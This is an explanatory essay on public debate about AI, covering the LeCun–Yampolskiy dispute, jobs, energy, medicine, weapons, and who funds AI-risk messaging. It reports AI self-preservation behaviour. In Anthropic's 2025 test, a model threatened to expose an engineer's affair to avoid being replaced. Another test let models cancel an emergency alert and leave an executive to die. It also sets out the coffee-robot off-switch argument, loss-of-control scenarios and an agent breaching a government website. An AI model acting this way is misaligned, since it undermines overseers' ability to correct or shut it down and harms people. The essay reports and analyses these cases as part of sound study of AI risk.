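Several of LeCun's premises are about how fast AI will develop. He expects no single moment when somebody switches on a superintelligence. Instead, he thinks developers will first build systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot, then improve them and add guardrails as they go. He expects human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much longer, partly because he thought language models could not really reason or plan. That argument is now much weaker, because language models can plan and carry out long pieces of technical work.

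But slow progress would not refute Yampolskiy. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he accepts that developers may do a good job with GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7, and that defenders can "keep up for a while", though not indefinitely. More useful evidence would be whether developers fix each generation's safety faults before the next one arrives, and whether that gets easier or harder. A long run of fixed faults would support LeCun's view, though it could not prove that the next generation will be safe.

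LeCun disputes the idea that an intelligent system will want to dominate. He says evolution built this desire into social species such as baboons, wolves and humans, but not into orangutans, which are nearly as smart as we are, and that nobody has to build it into a machine. Researchers can test this by giving an AI system an ordinary task and watching whether it tries, unprompted, to gain power or avoid being switched off. The result would matter less to Yampolskiy than LeCun supposes, because the 31 premises don't include the claim that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Yampolskiy's argument relies on bugs, deception, malicious users and unpredictable behaviour, so a system could kill people without wanting to dominate them.

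The sharpest disagreement is about whether developers will be able to correct their mistakes. LeCun compares AI with jet engines, which engineers made very reliable over decades without a general theory of safe engines. He expects some AI guardrails to fail and developers to fix them, and he calls it ridiculous to think that a slight error would kill everyone. Yampolskiy says that the damage from a failure grows with the power of the system. He argues that someone whose account is hacked can get a new password and credit card, but humanity gets only one chance with a superintelligence.

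The jet engine comparison works only if people survive the failures they learn from. A failed engine can kill a few hundred people, but engineers survive to investigate it. Records of AI accidents could show whether the harm from a typical failure grows as systems become more capable. But the only direct test of Yampolskiy's premise that one failure could kill everyone would be the disaster itself.

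LeCun also makes an argument that is not among his 12 premises. If someone's AI goes rogue, he told Fridman, other people can send their own AI against it, "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". A foreign government's propaganda system would have to get past each citizen's AI assistant, which would treat its messages like spam. Yampolskiy answers that an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to protect everything. Computer security offers some evidence, since AI now helps both attackers and defenders. People could compare how quickly defenders find and repair flaws with how quickly attackers use them. LeCun's argument also assumes that no system gets far ahead of the others, because he expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry.

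This last assumption leads LeCun and Yampolskiy to opposite policies. LeCun thinks that a few companies with closed systems are a far bigger danger than anything else, and he wants developers to publish their models so that people with different cultures and opinions can build their own assistants. Yampolskiy compares publishing advanced AI to handing out nuclear weapons. They could learn something from incidents in which people misuse published models, if they compared the harm with what the same people could have done using closed ones. That comparison would not settle how much concentrated power is worth accepting for more security, which is partly a question of values.

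### Jobs and companionship

Guests were more hopeful about jobs than about extinction. The models found 66 optimistic conclusions about jobs, 36 pessimistic ones and 18 neutral ones. Forecasts were the most common root of disagreement, at 47.8%, followed by causes. Only about a third of the optimistic and pessimistic pairs on jobs contained a real conflict, compared with about four in five on existential risk. For example, an optimist who says that AI will take over dull tasks and a pessimist who says that the profits will go to the rich can both be right.

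The economist Paul Krugman and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former AI researcher, disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Krugman did not see robots taking all our jobs. Lee thought that software could already replace routine office work such as data entry and customer service, and that job losses would be modest for five years and then grow quickly. Employment figures for those occupations can show who is right, although economists would still have to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

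Sam Altman and the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio agree that automation will eliminate jobs. Altman expects new and better jobs to follow and society to become much richer. Dalio thinks that automation widens gaps in wealth and opportunity, which will not close without deliberate policy, and he wants governments to treat the problem as an emergency. Evidence could help resolve part of this dispute, such as data on what displaced workers earn some years later. But the two also judge the change differently, and wage data can't determine how much a society that gains on average owes to the people who lose.

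On social relationships, including friendship and romance with AI, the models classified 36 conclusions as optimistic, 29 as pessimistic and 33 as neutral. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said that 80% of conversations with her product make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist and podcaster Andrew Huberman worried about AI personas on dating platforms because he values real human contact more. Better measurements could show whether Replika's users are still less lonely a year later, but they could not settle Huberman's concern about whether comfort from a machine is an acceptable substitute for human contact.

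Values are the source of 29.6% of the conflicts about relationships, a much larger share than in the other two debates. But guests also rely on values more often when they talk about relationships, so the expected share is 25.7%. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions. Disagreements about causes are still the largest group. For example, guests disagree about whether AI companions relieve loneliness or replace human partners, which researchers can study by following users over time.

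### Energy, climate, medicine and weapons

Truong and colleagues also published counts for every topic. These four subjects come up often in public arguments about AI, but they account for few of the conclusions.

| Topic | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use and environmental costs of AI | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| AI as a help with climate and environment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scientific discovery and medicine | 11 | 1 | 1 |
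| Autonomous weapons and military escalation | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| Biological weapons made with AI's help | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Chemical and nuclear weapons | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The climate row contains one conclusion and the row for chemical and nuclear weapons contains two, too few to support any general statement about what guests think. The energy row covers the electricity and other resources that AI uses, so it does not measure hopes that AI will make energy cheap. Its 18 conclusions are split almost evenly, which mainly suggests that these guests had no common view.

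Of the 13 conclusions about medicine, 11 were optimistic and one was pessimistic. That is a very small number for nearly 500 interviews, and one or two enthusiastic guests could have supplied several of the optimistic ones. Guests may talk about cures more often than the count suggests, because in the 2025 version the researchers kept only conclusions that directly concerned AI's risks and impacts. An hour on how an AI system predicts the shape of proteins might add nothing to the count.

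The figures for autonomous and biological weapons are a little more reliable. Pessimistic conclusions outnumber optimistic ones by about two to one on autonomous weapons and nearly three to one on biological weapons. One conclusion can appear under several topics, so adding these rows together could count it more than once.

### How far to trust the study

Truong and colleagues have in effect done the analysis twice. The 2025 version used 463 transcripts and found 1,130 conclusions. On existential risk, 36.9% of its roots were causes, 26.7% forecasts and 18.8% facts, all close to the revised figures. But values rose from 1.2% of roots to 11.1% in the revision, and definitions fell from 17.3% to 4.0%. The researchers first concluded that these disputes involve no significant disagreement about moral values, which is too strong given the new numbers. The finding that causes and forecasts are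 the largest categories seems solid, but the exact share of values depends on how the models do the analysis.

Both versions could share a bias. In an earlier test by two of the researchers, language models identified the source of conflicts from written descriptions almost as well as people did, but too often attributed them to differences in causal beliefs. If newer models have the same bias, the 40.1% for causes is too high, and repeating the analysis with similar models would not reveal the error.

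Two human reviewers independently read 200 of the extracted arguments. Neither found any invented content, and they had no reservations about 196 of the arguments. This is good evidence that the extracted arguments reflect what guests said. The reviewers did not check the harder step of deciding where two arguments diverge. The only test of that step is whether the two models agree with each other, and they could agree and still be wrong. On existential risk, both models found the same conflict about 74% of the time, and when they did, they classified it as the same type 85% of the time.

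The unstated premises may make guests look more united on values than they are. In the 2025 version, guests left more than 90% of the value premises unsaid, so the models supplied them. These include all five value premises in Yampolskiy's argument, among them the premise that the destruction of humanity is bad. A model will probably add the same sensible value to almost everybody's argument, which would hide any disagreement about that value. Some guests do seem to hold different values. Four argued that machines could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died out, and the models counted this as a reason for optimism, though many people would consider that outcome a disaster.

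Pairing people who never spoke to each other also creates some doubtful disagreements. Mark Zuckerberg told Fridman about meetings in which some participants would be realistic avatars. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned of machines that capture human intimacy, and called them weapons of mass destruction. The models classified this as a disagreement about facts, but the two men were discussing different products, and Harari's phrase is at least partly a moral judgement.

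In the 2025 version, about 88% of the speakers on AI risk were men, and more than 60% were academics or technology executives. In the revised version, the odds that an industry leader reached an optimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one were about 1.5 times those of an academic. Commercial interest may explain this, but people who expect AI to go well may also be more likely to start AI companies. After ChatGPT's release, the odds of a pessimistic conclusion rose by almost half. Fridman may have invited more worried people, or his guests may have become more worried, but the counts don't show which.

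Truong and colleagues chose this podcast partly because its guests influence many people, but they collected no data on listeners. The study therefore doesn't show whether people who heard both LeCun and Yampolskiy noticed that they agreed about present chatbots, or remembered only that one was calm and the other was not. The analysis also ignores audience size, so an argument counts the same whether millions of people played the episode or few finished it.

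## How do these conversations set AI's promise against its dangers?

On Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would help cure cancer and might help eradicate tropical diseases, then added, "But there are these immense and grave risks." Many guests pair hopes and fears this way, usually without explaining how they are connected. Some of the dangers come from the same abilities that would produce the benefits, while others, such as higher electricity bills and armed drones, don't depend on any great advance in AI.

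### Cheap energy

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Fortune's editor that a "new golden era of discovery" would come within 10 or 15 years. He expects AI to find new materials that will solve the energy crisis through breakthroughs in fusion or solar power, and he calls the result "radical abundance" (Fortune, 2026). Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms together, as the Sun does. Its fuel is plentiful and it emits no carbon dioxide, but engineers have been trying to build a fusion power plant since the 1950s.

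In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October 2025, Sam Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that energy is the main limit on building more computing capacity for AI. He expected natural gas to supply the extra power at first, and fusion and solar to take over later. Altman has a financial interest in that forecast, since he invested $375 million in the fusion company Helion in 2021.

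Other guests see different obstacles. Elon Musk wants to put data centres in space, where solar panels get almost constant sunlight, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Shortform's episode summary, *#2501*, reports that Marc Andreessen told Joe Rogan in May 2026 that regulation stops people from building nuclear plants and data centres. If Andreessen is right, smarter AI won't do much for the power supply, because engineers already know how to build nuclear plants.

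Hassabis gives the fullest account of how AI would help. He looks for "root node" problems, which make many other problems easier once solved. In Versolexis's transcript of his December 2025 conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he calls AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, the proof that AI can solve such problems. His next candidates include better batteries, fusion and a superconductor that works at room temperature.

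A superconductor carries electric current without losing energy as heat, but the known ones need extreme cold or enormous pressure. One that worked in ordinary conditions could make the magnets in a fusion reactor much simpler. Better batteries would store solar power for the night. The search for new superconductors and the search for new battery materials use a similar method. An AI system learns from known materials and predicts the properties of a huge number of unknown ones, then chemists make and test the most promising.

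Fusion reactors also need better control of their plasma, an electrically charged gas. In a tokamak, the most common type of reactor, magnets hold a ring of plasma hotter than the centre of the Sun. The plasma can become unstable in a fraction of a second, so a computer must keep adjusting the magnets. Plasma is hard to predict because small changes can have large effects. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* (July 2025), Hassabis and Fridman agreed that learning systems might do surprisingly well on such problems, including fluid flow.

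AI has already done some of this work. In 2022 DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory trained a program in simulation, then used it to hold plasma in several shapes in a real tokamak. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to avoid it. DeepMind's GNoME system proposed 2.2 million new crystals in 2023 and picked out 380,000 as the most stable. But the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined these proposals and found little evidence of materials that were new, credible and useful at once.

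Commercial fusion power was still a forecast in late 2026. Helion had heated plasma to 150 million degrees by February. Fortune called this a milestone that could bring the first power to the grid in 2028. Helion got that far mainly by building and testing a series of machines.

Even working fusion reactors might not make power cheap. Existing nuclear plants use very little fuel for the energy they produce, yet their electricity is often expensive because the plants cost so much to build. Fusion plants may have the same problem. Households would also still pay for the poles and wires that deliver electricity, even if generating it cost nothing.

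### The electricity AI uses now

Critics of data centres reply that AI is raising electricity demand, and people's bills, long before any of these breakthroughs arrives. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated that American data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028.

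In a 2026 interview for the business podcast and magazine Colossus, OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed a plan to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week. That would come to 52 gigawatts after a year. Running constantly, it would use about 455 terawatt-hours a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2024.

The best evidence about electricity bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand is high. In the auction for the year starting in June 2025, the price rose to more than nine times the previous year's. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to data centres, including some not yet built. That $9.3 billion is about $140 per person in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

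Data centres don't always raise bills. Another Berkeley study found that inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall between 2019 and 2024 in the American states where demand grew fastest, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. So a data centre can lower its neighbours' bills while the grid has spare power plants and lines, and raise them once it needs new ones. PJM appears to have run out of spare capacity.

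In an interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis argued that AI can solve its own energy problem, partly by making national grids 30 to 40% more efficient. American power lines lose only about 5% of the electricity they carry, so most of the gain would have to come from somewhere else. Grid operators could, for instance, run existing plants and lines closer to their limits, which would postpone some construction but not save much fuel.

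So far, AI may have helped fusion most by bringing it customers. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy electricity from the fusion company Helion, and Google made a similar deal with Commonwealth Fusion Systems in 2025. Both want the power largely for data centres. But a reactor that may open in the 2030s won't help a New Jersey family whose electricity bill goes up in 2026. Podcast guests who promise abundance seldom discuss how to compensate people who pay first and may not benefit.

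### Medicine

The promise of new medicines has stronger evidence behind it. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, and he was interested in science long before he had a company to promote. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), James Manyika, a Google executive, says science was Hassabis's ultimate goal from early on. Hassabis told Fortune that within 10 to 15 years AI would cure major diseases and fit treatments to individual patients.

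Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a drug, but companies must then test the drug on people. This takes years, and about nine in ten drugs that reach this stage fail. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree with sceptics that these trials are the bottleneck, but think sceptics give up too early. They think sceptics should ask how to make testing faster, perhaps by replacing part of it with computer simulation. AI could also help by choosing better candidates, so that fewer fail.

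### Weapons, cyberattacks and the race with China

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further instructions. For example, a drone might search a field for tanks and dive at the first one it recognises. Such a drone needs a camera and good recognition software, so the danger does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence, as the hope of AI-designed reactors does.

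Tristan Harris, who has been a guest of both Rogan and Steven Bartlett, focuses on the race to build such systems. He argues that companies and governments hurry because they expect their rivals to do the same and think the winner will gain a lasting economic and military lead. The outcome could be bad for everyone even if nobody wants it. When people answer that America must beat China, he replies that America beat China to social media, and asks whether that made the country stronger. Musk, by contrast, told Patel that China would win unless he builds the robots, chip factories and space data centres he is planning, according to Mowshowitz's account.

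Nuclear command, the system through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order a launch, comes up often in these conversations. Speakers worry that AI might mistake something harmless for an attack, or that a president with ten minutes to decide would just follow its advice. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Harris cites this on air as evidence that rivals can cooperate on AI. The agreement is a modest precedent because it includes no inspections and does not limit the software that advises the humans.

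Governments have moved more slowly on other weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, countries at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop, a defence news site, reported on an internal memo that sets a target for the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. On that schedule, it would start work more than a year before the experts' deadline.

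Cyberattacks have given podcasters a more immediate example. On 29 September 2026, in a conversation with the comedian Sam Morril, Rogan compared the situation with AI to *1984*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, according to indy100's *Joe Rogan shares his fears over the future of AI*. He also asked what would happen when AI systems went from breaking into websites to taking over the power grid. His concern about websites had a factual basis, because OpenAI had apologised that week after one of its autonomous agents breached an Australian government website.

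Two months later, Rogan went further than the evidence supported. After failures at Microsoft, several banks and the American air traffic system, he told the YouTube essayist Bob Gymlan there was "so much evidence" of something that "they're not totally in control of". According to RadarOnline's *Joe Rogan Sounds Alarm Over Major 'Worldwide' Tech Outages* (2026), Microsoft blamed a software bug, the transportation secretary blamed a badly installed router, and the banks' problems were mostly internal too. Rogan also tends to conflate misuse of AI with loss of control over it, perhaps because a blackout looks the same to the people affected whether a foreign army ordered it or an AI caused it on its own.

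### The robot that fetches coffee

Guests often explain loss of control with a story that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made well known. A guest on Clearer Thinking, the mathematician Spencer Greenberg's podcast, told it in about 2023. Someone orders a robot with an off button to fetch coffee. The robot predicts that there will be coffee only if nobody presses the button, so it tries to stop the person from pressing it. It does this even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving, because staying on helps with almost any task.

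The guest preferred the simpler argument that people won't press the button. Companies depend on AI for their value and are building it into infrastructure, and millions of people use it every day. Hobbyists run open models on their own computers, so no single switch would turn everything off. This argument assumes only that people find AI too useful to give up, not that the AI resists, so a successful product could make loss of control more likely.

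Yampolskiy's conversation with Rogan in July 2025 included a third version. Shortform's *#2345* summarises it as the fear that a superintelligence may develop its own goals, which could differ from what people intended. The coffee robot keeps the goal it was given, so someone who doubts that machines can form their own goals has a reason to reject the summary's version but not the robot story.

One weakness of the robot story is that it assumes a machine that cares about nothing except coffee. Developers try to train their models to accept being switched off, and the models mostly do. But in a test Anthropic reported in 2025, it gave its model Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job and let it read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic had designed the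 scenario to leave few other options, so the result shows that a model can behave like the coffee robot, but not how often one would do so in ordinary work.

### Hassabis on Fridman's podcast, and Rogan with Sam Tallent

Fridman's July 2025 conversation with Hassabis is mostly about AI's promise. They begin with whether AI can learn the patterns in nature, then discuss simulating living cells, the path to AGI, and the computing power and energy it will need. Hassabis bets on fusion and solar, and imagines power so cheap that countries could desalinate seawater wherever they needed fresh water. Fridman asks about p(doom) much later, after they discuss competition between companies. Hassabis declines to give a number because he thinks it would suggest a precision that nobody has, but he says the risk is real. He worries about people misusing AI and about systems becoming hard to control as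 they act more independently.

Fridman discusses AI's promise and its dangers separately and never asks how they relate. He could have asked whether designing a fusion reactor requires the kind of system that might escape control. AlphaFold can only predict the structures of molecules, and the program that steered plasma in 2022 can only adjust magnets. Neither could resist being switched off. If specialised tools like these are enough for fusion, people could have much of the promise without the danger. Hassabis would probably answer that general systems will discover far more, because they can also come up with the questions. Researchers could measure how much more, and the answer matters a great deal to anyone who wants to stop AGI but still use AI to develop medicines.

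Rogan's November 2026 conversation with the comedian Sam Tallent pairs hope and fear much more abruptly. *تحذير من حرب محتملة مع كائنات غير بشرية!* (2026), a report by the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria, says the two were discussing jobs lost to automation. Rogan said AI was a form of digital life rather than a technology, and would become infinitely smarter than people. He predicted that within five to ten years humans would no longer be the apex predator and something else would have absolute control over them. He thought it was already too late to prevent this.

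In the same conversation, Rogan predicted that AI would soon develop technologies that people have failed to develop for decades, including cold fusion for clean energy. He cited the mathematician Eric Weinstein's remark that mathematics was "broken" now that AI had solved supposedly impossible problems in seconds. Rogan seems to reason that if AI can break mathematics, it can do the same to physics and to us.

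Cold fusion is different from the fusion that Hassabis and Altman talk about. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature, but other laboratories could not reproduce it. The reactors that companies are building need plasma at 100 million degrees or more. Neither Rogan nor Tallent is a scientist, and a listener could easily have come away thinking that AI was about to make a discredited idea work.

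Rogan also worried that a foreign state might gain control of a superintelligence and use it to shut down American infrastructure. This fits badly with his prediction that humans won't be able to control a superintelligence, because a foreign government then couldn't use one as a weapon. Both fears could be reasonable if governments directed the early systems and lost control of later ones, but he doesn't seem to have described that sequence.

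Coverage abroad emphasized the conversation's dangers over its hopeful part. Alsumaria's headline warns of a possible war with non-human beings. The Ukrainian outlet TSN published a similarly titled Russian-language report, *Война людей и нелюдей* ("War of People and Non-People"), based on a Daily Mail article. It covers the apex predator, the power grid and Rogan's advice to grow your own food but leaves out fusion, so its readers would have got only the fears.

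Rogan himself swings between hope and fear. On 17 September he described a "crazy hope" that AI could take over the work of government, which he thought might end wars (Scribner, 2026, *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*, Axios). Twelve days later he told Morril "we're in trouble". In early November he predicted that something would rule over us. He then told Gymlan, in an episode that made the news on 23 November, that he was nervous but not scared, and "We're going to be okay." The future he hopes for and the one he fears differ mainly in whether the AI is kind, because an AI that governed well enough to end wars, and that nobody could remove, would also have absolute control over people.

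### Does AI have to be extremely capable?

Several prominent people openly link AI's promise to its dangers. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, found with the company's Claude. Days later Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he expected AI to outperform the best humans in almost every field and warned that people could lose control of it as it improved itself. Altman has linked the two for years. Basu's *why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society* quotes a blog post in which Altman hoped that AGI would help humanity "maximally flourish" and said that this would mean navigating "massive risks".

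People who think AI's benefits and dangers come from the same abilities see each advance as a reason for both more hope and more fear. If an AI can design a reactor that thousands of physicists could not, it can probably also find weaknesses in a power grid. So someone who expects AI to cure every disease within a decade but dismisses the dangers as science fiction owes listeners an explanation, as does someone who fears superintelligence but calls the cures hype.

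Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the picture of AI that both sides share. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They think a normal technology can still be important, since electricity changed nearly everything. They object to treating AI as a separate species with a will of its own, and they think people can and should keep control of it without drastic new policies.

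*AI as Normal Technology*, in the version published in its authors' newsletter, AI Snake Oil, separates three processes that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, companies build applications with them, and people and organisations adopt the applications. Adoption is the slowest, so the authors expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. Factories took about 40 years to get much out of electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. As AI improves, the authors expect people to spend more of their work supervising it. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

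AI has improved a great deal since then, and their November 2026 statement, written with Rishi Bommasani, has a different emphasis. Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI could speed up its own development, but report that expert reviewers rejected research papers by AI agents. They now disagree mainly with the belief that a capable enough AI would overcome every obstacle to its use. They find this belief among AI company heads who predict a century of progress in a few years and, more surprisingly, among some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe.

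Energy and medicine both fit this view fairly well. A perfect reactor design would still need a site, a licence, a builder and a connection to the grid, and a perfect drug would still need patients willing to test it. Superintelligence might shorten these steps, but guests who promise abundance in 10 years usually say little about how it would do so.

The view is weaker on the dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their 2025 essay, so it offers little reassurance about autonomous weapons. The obstacles to adoption also don't slow everyone equally. A hospital has to wait for regulators before it uses a new AI system, while a criminal who wants to attack the hospital's computers does not. If that difference is large, the harms could arrive before the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by calling resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover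 from attacks, the most neglected defence. For the hospital, that would mean fixing its software quickly and being able to treat patients when the computers are down.

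## Who pays to shape what people hear about AI?

Nonprofits that fear AI could cause human extinction pay popular video creators to explain the danger. Investors who want light regulation pay creators too, but they put far more money into election advertising, most of which never mentions AI. AI companies and their executives fund both sides of the fight over regulation.

### What AI safety groups buy

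ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has a YouTube channel whose videos had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report from April 2026 carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. One collaboration that ControlAI paid for in 2025 had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million.

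Most of that difference comes from the audiences that the creators already had. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026), the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, counts 14 videos made with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. Miotti also reports that over 30,000 people used the group's online tools to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. Writing to a lawmaker takes more effort than watching a video, so the messages are better evidence of an effect than views are. But some of the people who sent them may have found the tools without the videos, or already been worried about AI.

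The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, pays creators through its Digital Media Accelerator. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects in about a year, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* lists examples of what it might fund, including YouTube explainers, a TikTok account with daily AI news and a podcast series. In September 2026 the institute began to prioritise loss of control, recent AI incidents and machines replacing people. It also made a $250,000 grant, announced in its *AI Narrative Project* (2026), to get storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media.

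The institute spends much more on advertising. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, reports that it spent $8 million on advertisements in key American states. The advertisements used a mother's account of her child's suicide to argue for regulation. Although the institute is best known for its warnings about superintelligence, these advertisements were about a present harm.

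The Frame Fellowship trains creators, and from January to March 2026 it brought 11 of them, chosen from more than 150 applicants, to San Francisco for eight weeks. They had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, which could mean lost jobs as well as catastrophe. Frame Fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* estimates that they made over 260 pieces with more than 7 million views, an average of about 27,000 each. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows got funding or contracts from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and others. Creators can therefore earn part of their living by covering AI risk, which gives them a reason to stay with the subject. A second group began a ten-week programme on 7 September, according to Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows*.

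At a Frame event in Berkeley, the YouTuber Drew Spartz explained how much a title can matter. His video about a chatbot's blackmail threat in an Anthropic test flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was probably a test in which models could cancel an emergency alert and leave a trapped executive to die. Anthropic invented that scenario and designed it to be extreme.

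The new title had some basis in the paper, but people who saw only the title would not have known the victim was fictional. The case doesn't prove that one word brought in 10 million views, since YouTube might have started to recommend the video for other reasons. Still, creators usually earn more when more people watch, so they have a reason to choose the most frightening accurate word even when no sponsor asks for it.

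### What the industry buys

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it works independently of the candidates. Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 and would support politicians friendly to AI in both parties and oppose others, according to Fortune (2025). By November 2026 it had received $125 million. The donors were OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Meta planned to put another $65 million into two super PACs for state elections, according to *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

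Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Leading the Future passes most of its money to two groups, Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans. A Think Big ad praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement, while an American Mission ad called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI. Leading the Future had planned this from the start, copying the cryptocurrency industry, which found in 2024 that it did better by talking about whatever voters already cared about. Because such ads don't discuss AI, they can hardly change what viewers think of it, though they can influence who writes the laws on it.

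The opposing network, Public First, wants stricter rules and works in much the same way, with one super PAC for each party and advertisements that often leave out AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, the nonprofit behind it, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. That condition has limited effect because a large gift for other purposes frees other donors' money for campaigning.

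The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, the contests in which parties choose their candidates. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill as a New York state legislator. He lost in June. Both networks then became much more cautious, and Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash.

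Brockman also withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. He and his wife had faced criticism from OpenAI employees who want stronger regulation, according to newmoney's Greek report *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*. In November's elections, most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost. Democrats won heavily, so many of the Republicans it backed would have lost regardless of its spending.

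Leading the Future's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, addresses public opinion more directly. It opposes state AI laws and wants Congress to override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. WIRED found that the group had paid for a two-phase social media campaign, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In the first phase, lifestyle creators praised American AI while showing their family routines or giving productivity tips. In the second, marketing agencies offered creators money to warn about China, at $5,000 per TikTok video according to the Russian news site The Insider. In one suggested script, the creator says she has just learned how hard China is trying to overtake America in AI, and that this could put her children's personal data at risk.

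A larger operation may exist on X. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026 by a watchdog called the Midas Project, identifies more than 80 influencers who were probably paid to link to particular articles. They took part in at least two dozen campaigns on AI, and only three of the articles were cautious about AI. The most common themes were support for Nvidia's chip sales to China and attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as too "woke", so the campaigns did not serve the AI industry as a whole.

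AI companies also pay creators to advertise their products. In August 2026 several filmmakers on YouTube angered their fans by promoting the AI video company Higgsfield, according to The Verge's *Major YouTube creators are facing backlash for accepting AI money*. Other creators had posted what looked like offers from Higgsfield's publicity firms. Some investors reach audiences through their own programmes instead. Andreessen Horowitz produces podcasts, and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, became known to many listeners as a host of *All-In*. News organisations also have ties to the industry. The Washington Post, for example, has a content partnership with OpenAI, which it mentioned in its report on the safety groups.

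### How viewers learn who paid

When a creator marks a YouTube video as a paid promotion, viewers see a notice for the first ten seconds, according to YouTube's *Add paid product placements, sponsorships & endorsements*. The notice doesn't name the sponsor, so viewers have to learn that from the creator. The Future of Life Institute requires the creators it funds to disclose its support in a way that suits their platform, but someone who sees only a short clip may still miss the disclosure.

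On 1 April 2026, during the first phase of Build American AI's campaign, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted a call to invest in American technology. She marked the post as an advertisement but did not name the advertiser, according to WIRED. When The Insider checked later, the post included a line about her partnership with Build American AI.

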